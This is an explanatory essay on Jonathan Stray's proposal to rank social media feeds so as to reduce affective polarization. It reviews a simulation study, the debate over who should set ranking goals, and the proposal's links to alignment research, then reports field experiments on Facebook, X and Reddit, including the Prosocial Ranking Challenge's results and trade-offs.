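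The depolarizing version performed worse for the simulated platform. Users clicked on 51% of its recommendations and 23% of them quit, compared with 60% and 15% for a version that earned a point for every click. A third version, which earned points only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, drove users to both extremes but kept more clicks and users than the depolarizing version, with a click rate of 59% and 18% quitting. Sparr explains that the polarizing version, unlike the depolarizing one, could make use of people's recoil from opposing posts.

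The thesis contains no data from real users, and Sparr assumed the rule by which posts change beliefs, so it shows what software would learn if beliefs did change that way, not that they do. It is also about opinions, whereas Stray is concerned with dislike. Sparr cites Stray's paper as an attempt to influence users for a good purpose, but drawing everybody toward the political center is close to what Stray says he does not want. The trade-offs may not carry over to real feeds either. Stray's later field experiments, discussed in *Field experiments on real feeds since the paper*, led to an article titled *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

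The simulation also does not confirm Stray's fear about ordinary feeds. The version that earned a point for every click left the two camps slightly further apart on average, but with fewer people at the extremes. But Sparr's simulated users do not click more when they are angry, so making them angry would not have earned the software more points. Sparr also describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender that sought clicks did learn to polarize people. Whether software learns to polarize people in these models depends on what the modeler assumes about them, so only data from real platforms can settle the question.

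### Who sets the weight

Stray saw nothing wrong in principle with trying to influence people. He told Hendrix that education and public health do it all the time, and that the question is which kinds of influence are legitimate. He also argued that "there's no neutrality here", since a platform influences people even if it declines to choose a goal.

Stray is right that every ranking has effects, but the system he described would predict which posts would change a particular reader's mind, which a feed sorted by date does not do. A school also publishes its curriculum, so parents can object to it, while users could hardly notice that a feed was warming them toward a party. The argument that no ranking is neutral therefore supports measuring polarization and rejecting redesigns that make it worse. It gives much weaker support to predicting and steering individuals' feelings, for which a company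 would need users' consent or at least their knowledge.

A platform could also use the same method to increase polarization. If λ in the formula is −1, post A scores 0.90 and post B scores 0.50, so the platform promotes the more divisive post. A government or an owner with a political interest would only have to change the sign of λ. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this danger in *Bridging Systems* and conclude that the technology may be worth developing only if the risk of such misuse is low enough.

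Stray left open who should decide what these systems do. At the end of the interview, after saying that "we" should specify this, he asked, "Who's the 'we'?" He did not want a few executives and engineers to choose, and he thought companies had little reason to act while anything they did would bring political trouble. He hoped for some agreement outside the companies first. Ovadya and Thorburn suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group deliberates on such a question, supported by software that collects opinions from a much larger public. An assembly could sensibly debate whether a platform should give up 2% of its engagement for a measurable drop in hostility, but it is harder to see how one assembly could do this for a platform that operates in a hundred countries with different conflicts.

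### The paper's place in work on alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Some became interested in recommenders because these systems were already shaping billions of people's lives while optimizing for something only loosely related to what those people value. Vendrov and Nixon made this case in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good. They argued mainly that the work would help align much more capable AI later. Both problems involve learning from scarce human feedback and withstanding people who try to game the system, and researchers can use recommenders to test ideas on real users right away. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders might solve 1% to 10% of the larger problem, though Vendrov had very little confidence in the essay's figures.

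They also foresaw a problem with reducing hostility. A system that suppresses anger in general will also suppress justified anger, such as anger at genocide or at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. In October 2021, after Shah pointed out how weak the evidence was, they added a note conceding that the concrete harms they had attributed to recommenders were speculative.

Shah also rejected their main argument. He thought the central difficulty in alignment is AI that makes its own plans in unfamiliar situations, which recommenders do not do, so researchers who care about that problem should work on it directly. But he accepted that someone might want to work on recommenders because they reach so many people, and he gave Stray's paper as an example of such work that he liked. It probably helped that Stray's case does not depend on social media being the main cause of polarization, so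 most of Shah's doubts about the harms do not undermine it.

In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and 20 coauthors, including employees of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, treat polarization as one concern among many, alongside misinformation and addiction. They cite the depolarization paper on this concern and discuss how the values they want recommenders to serve can conflict. They also generalize Stray's point that a system needs a stated goal, arguing that it may be impossible to build a recommender that avoids bad outcomes without defining good ones, because the software has to optimize for something. To draw up their list of values, they consulted about 40 people from organizations in the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit. This begins to address who should decide, but the group consulted was small and made up of experts.

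*Bridging Systems* takes its goal of conflict transformation directly from Stray and treats the survey idea as one of several ways to reach it. Ovadya and Thorburn added much of what his proposal lacked, including a distinction between measuring how good relations are at a given moment and measuring whether a platform is improving them. In their 2023 essay, Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri added the experience of peacebuilders and a list of design changes. Stray's paper has also had some influence outside this group. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), a survey of research on recommenders with social aims, mentions it alongside work on bridging.

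Stray, Ovadya, Thorburn and Iyer later wrote the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report on recommender design, with 12 others. It keeps the part of Stray's proposal that has held up best. *Better Feeds* argues that platforms should find out what users value over the long term, which requires data other than engagement, such as surveys. It also calls on companies to disclose how their systems work, offer users real choices with good defaults, and assess the long-term effects of their designs. But its proposed target is value to the user, not lower polarization. This target is easier to defend against the charge of manipulation, because users can say whether a feed is worth their time. However, pursuing it may not reduce polarization, since people may be satisfied with a feed that makes them despise their neighbors.

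Legislators have begun to address users' choices. *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes a Minnesota law, the Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, that would require platforms to let users say what they want to see and would limit optimization that ignores their answers. The institute's model bill would go further, according to the same article, by requiring platforms to take all reasonable steps to follow those preferences. Under either approach, users could ask for less hostility in their feeds, but those who enjoy it could keep it.

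## Field experiments on real feeds since the paper

Researchers have since run the large trials that Stray lacked in 2021. They found no effect on affective polarization when they used settings a platform already had, such as newest-first order, but a slight reduction when they moved or added posts based on the posts' content.

### Changing a platform's own settings

During the 2020 US election, Meta let university researchers alter the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. The researchers had the final say over what they published, and Meta could refuse a study design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

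For three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues showed the newest posts first to a random share of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, though fewer uvcivil posts on Facebook. In another experiment, they removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds (*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, 2023). Those people saw less political news and knew less about current events. Neither change significantly affected how people felt about the parties.

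A third experiment came closer to testing exposure diversity. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and moved down everything in the feed from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. Content from these sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%. Content from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and content from politically mixed sources rose by more. After up to three months, the researchers found no measurable change in affective polarization or in seven other political attitudes. They estimated that the study could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect Stray's team later found with other methods.

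A more likely explanation is that the new feeds were hardly more civil than the old ones. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of what people saw to 2.81%, a drop of about one post a day. Politics was also a small part of Facebook, at 6.9% of the median user's feed. So the experiment tested diversity with almost no added civility, and Stray had doubted that diversity alone would do much. The chronological experiment had a different problem, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking while it was running, so the control group was not using the ordinary algorithm.

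Experiments that turn an algorithm off may also miss effects it has already had. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Affective polarization did not change in either direction. But among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

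Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had led them to follow. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the result makes it harder to infer from Meta's experiments that ranking has no political effects, because participants in those experiments had already used the algorithm for years.

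### Moving hostile posts down

Settings give researchers only coarse control over a feed, and finer control has usually required a company's help. A browser extension can reorder the feed without that help. It intercepts the posts a platform has picked for a user and sends them to the researchers' server, which returns them in a different order before the page appears.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension on X with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts expressing at least four counted as hostile. These made up about a tenth of the average feed and a third of its political content.

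The researchers left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, which cut exposure by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, they added hostile posts from the user's own side. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. Time on X, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

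The opposite treatments had opposite effects of similar size, which is good evidence that hostile posts were the cause. About three quarters of participants noticed no change, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Moving hostile posts down removed nearly a third of the politics people would have seen. Some of the warming may therefore have come from seeing less politics of any kind, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of seeing less hostility. Piccardi and colleagues also accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and they ran the trial in the months before a presidential election, when hostile posts may matter most.

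### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray's own trial was much longer, and his team also tried to add good material to feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 9,386 American adults on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. The team held a competition for new ranking algorithms, built three of the entries, and added two rankings it chose itself. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings. The competition's judges included Chris Bail, whose Twitter experiment had found that exposure to opposing views can backfire, and Andrew Guess, who led two of the Meta studies.

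"Uprank Bridging" reorders posts and comments with the help of Perspective, a set of text classifiers made by Google's Jigsaw unit. Each item gets the average of its scores for six qualities: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" starts from the same average, B, and subtracts half of each of two others:

score = B − ½P − ½T

P covers manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and T covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. In an example with invented numbers, a moving story about a sick child that ends by calling the other party murderers has B = 0.5, P = 0.6 and T = 0.4, while a dry but fair post about hospital budgets has B = 0.3, P = 0.1 and T = 0. The first ranking places the story above the budget post, at 0.5 to 0.3. The second places the budget post higher, because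 the story scores 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0 and the budget post scores 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25.

The three competition winners add posts from outside the user's feed. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaces the most political fifth of posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. "Diverse Approval" replaces posts about politics and social issues with posts that a language model expects both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. The model rates each post from 1 to 5 for each party, and a post needs at least a 3 for both. "Add News" inserts articles from 95 reliable outlets, a quarter of them from the left, half from the center and a quarter from the right. The articles match topics the user already reads about. This resembles Levy's experiment, except that users do not have to subscribe to anything.

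### A small change in feelings

The team surveyed participants at sign-up, just before the November election, and just before the January inauguration, then compared changes in the treated groups with those in the control group. Its main measure was an index that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which was statistically significant.

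The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run rise in American affective polarization, which they put at 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about 2.5 years of that rise. This comparison makes the effect easy to overrate, because the average gap was about 40 degrees and the rankings closed less than 4% of it. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.79 and a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of 3 degrees to a very slight increase. The thermometer result alone is therefore not statistically significant at the 5% level, although the combined index is.

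People also cooled toward their own party, by about as much as they warmed to the other one, though neither shift was statistically significant on its own. If the thermometer result split the same way as the whole index, only about 0.7 of its 1.5 degrees came from warming toward the other party. Stray and colleagues call the 1.5 degrees similar to the 2.1 that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 is all warmth toward the other party. The longer trial therefore probably had a smaller effect on how people felt about their opponents. Cooling toward one's own party may be healthy if it means less blind loyalty, but most people wouldn't call it reconciliation.

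Two rankings reduced the index significantly on their own. Bold figures in the table are significant at the 5% level. "Experience" is an index of whether people had found something useful, meaningful, upsetting or bad for the world on the platforms. The last three columns show the change in minutes of active use per day.

| Ranking | Polarization (standard deviations) | Experience (standard deviations) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
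|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The trial was too small to tell the five rankings apart, so their order means little. It matters more that all five estimates point the same way. The result could still be a false positive, because the team registered ten main outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if the rankings had no effect. But the effect is probably real, though small, because reducing polarization was the main purpose of four of the five rankings,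 and the result agrees in direction with Levy's and with the ten-day trial on X.

The rankings had no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. General trust in people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. These results are close to what one would expect from Broockman and colleagues' trust-game experiments.

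### What it cost users and platforms

With the rankings pooled, Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The reason X differed is unknown. In total, people spent about 11 seconds less a day, from an average of about eight and a half minutes, a drop that was not significant at the 5% level.

These pooled figures call for caution because the statistical model may in effect have compared the control group only with the two Perspective rankings, which started about a month before the other three. The figures are almost identical to those for these two rankings combined, while a simple average of all five would give only about 0.13 extra minutes on X. Even so, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" lowered polarization with no significant loss of total time, so the two goals need not conflict.

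Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly because of "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests this may be because the team had no chance to test the rankings on users and refine them, or because more news about the other side is "kind of a downer". Either could be true, but a company could fix only the first. "Add News" therefore looks less attractive than its polarization result implies. The better candidate is the ranking that subtracts hostility, though Jigsaw helped pay for the trials of both rankings that use its software.

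### Who stayed, and for how long

The participants were an unusual group. The team screened more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and answered the first survey, and 3,739 of those completed the last one. People dropped out at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between groups is fair. But the results come from volunteers who were willing to keep the extension and answer surveys, and who do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. The extension could not change what they saw on their phones, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

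The "six months" is also overstated. Two rankings started on 6 September, and the others started in October and didn't reach Facebook until 21 October. The final survey closed on 20 January, so it measured feelings after three to four and a half months.

That is still far longer than most depolarization studies, whose larger effects fade within about two weeks. Suppose the effect of a one-off treatment shrinks steadily from the average of 5.4 degrees to zero over 14 days, for an average of 2.7 degrees over that period. A feed that holds a 1.5-degree effect would match that total after 25 days and then continue to add to it. This is a good argument for working on feeds. Stray goes further in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calling the effects of an algorithmic change permanent. The trial supports the claim that they can last for months while the new ranking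 is running, but the team did not follow people after switching it off.

### Which of the 2021 proposals were tested

Of Stray's proposals, ranking for civility has had the best test and the best results. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" is close to the civility classifier he described to Hendrix, and the ten-day trial on X used a cruder version. But neither trial isolated the effect of tone.

Results for diversity depend on the material people see. Facebook users who saw more from the other side in general were no less hostile, while those who saw balanced news from reliable outlets were slightly less hostile. "Diverse Approval" had the smallest effect of the five, which is disappointing because Ovadya and Thorburn considered that approach the most promising. However, the ranking relied on a language model's predictions of what each party would like, and the team did not systematically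 check them against real people's responses. A platform could use actual likes from both sides instead, and that version deserves a trial.

Both extension experiments also followed Stray's advice to judge ranking changes by surveying users. This worked, but recruitment for the longer trial cost more than $400,000. A platform could avoid most of that expense because it already has the users. Questions inside the feed had mixed success. Piccardi and colleagues got about 13 answers per person on feelings toward the other party in ten days, and measured clear effects. Stray's team asked one question a week, received only 2,721 answers on the same subject, and detected no effect.

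In these trials, researchers used rankings that favored qualities they expected to help, then surveyed readers to check whether they did. No one ranked posts by how much a model predicted they would change a reader's feelings, the idea that Stray had found scary. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues looked for the attitudes in posts that best predicted colder feelings, which included partisan animosity and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They did not forecast how a particular post would affect a particular reader.

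### Why a trial on individuals misses the creators

Stray expects a bigger effect if a platform adopts one of these rankings for everyone. The ranking would then cover phones too, and people who become less hostile would share fewer hostile posts with their friends. Above all, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write differently.

The trial was far too small to change what creators post. About 7,000 people had an altered feed, while Facebook alone had 231 million monthly adult users in the United States in 2020. If a senator's insult normally reached a million of those users, hiding it from every treated participant would reduce its views by about 30. The senator would not notice and would keep posting insults, which the control group and the treated participants' friends could still see. To measure how creators respond, a platform would have to change the feeds of most of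 their audience, for instance across one country or language, and compare their posts with those of similar creators elsewhere.

Members of Stray's team are working on GreenEarth, open-source software for building feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose their own algorithm. The public can use its rankings without waiting for a big company to act. But people who most enjoy fighting online probably won't choose a calmer feed, and creators will have little reason to write for the people who do until there are a great many of them.
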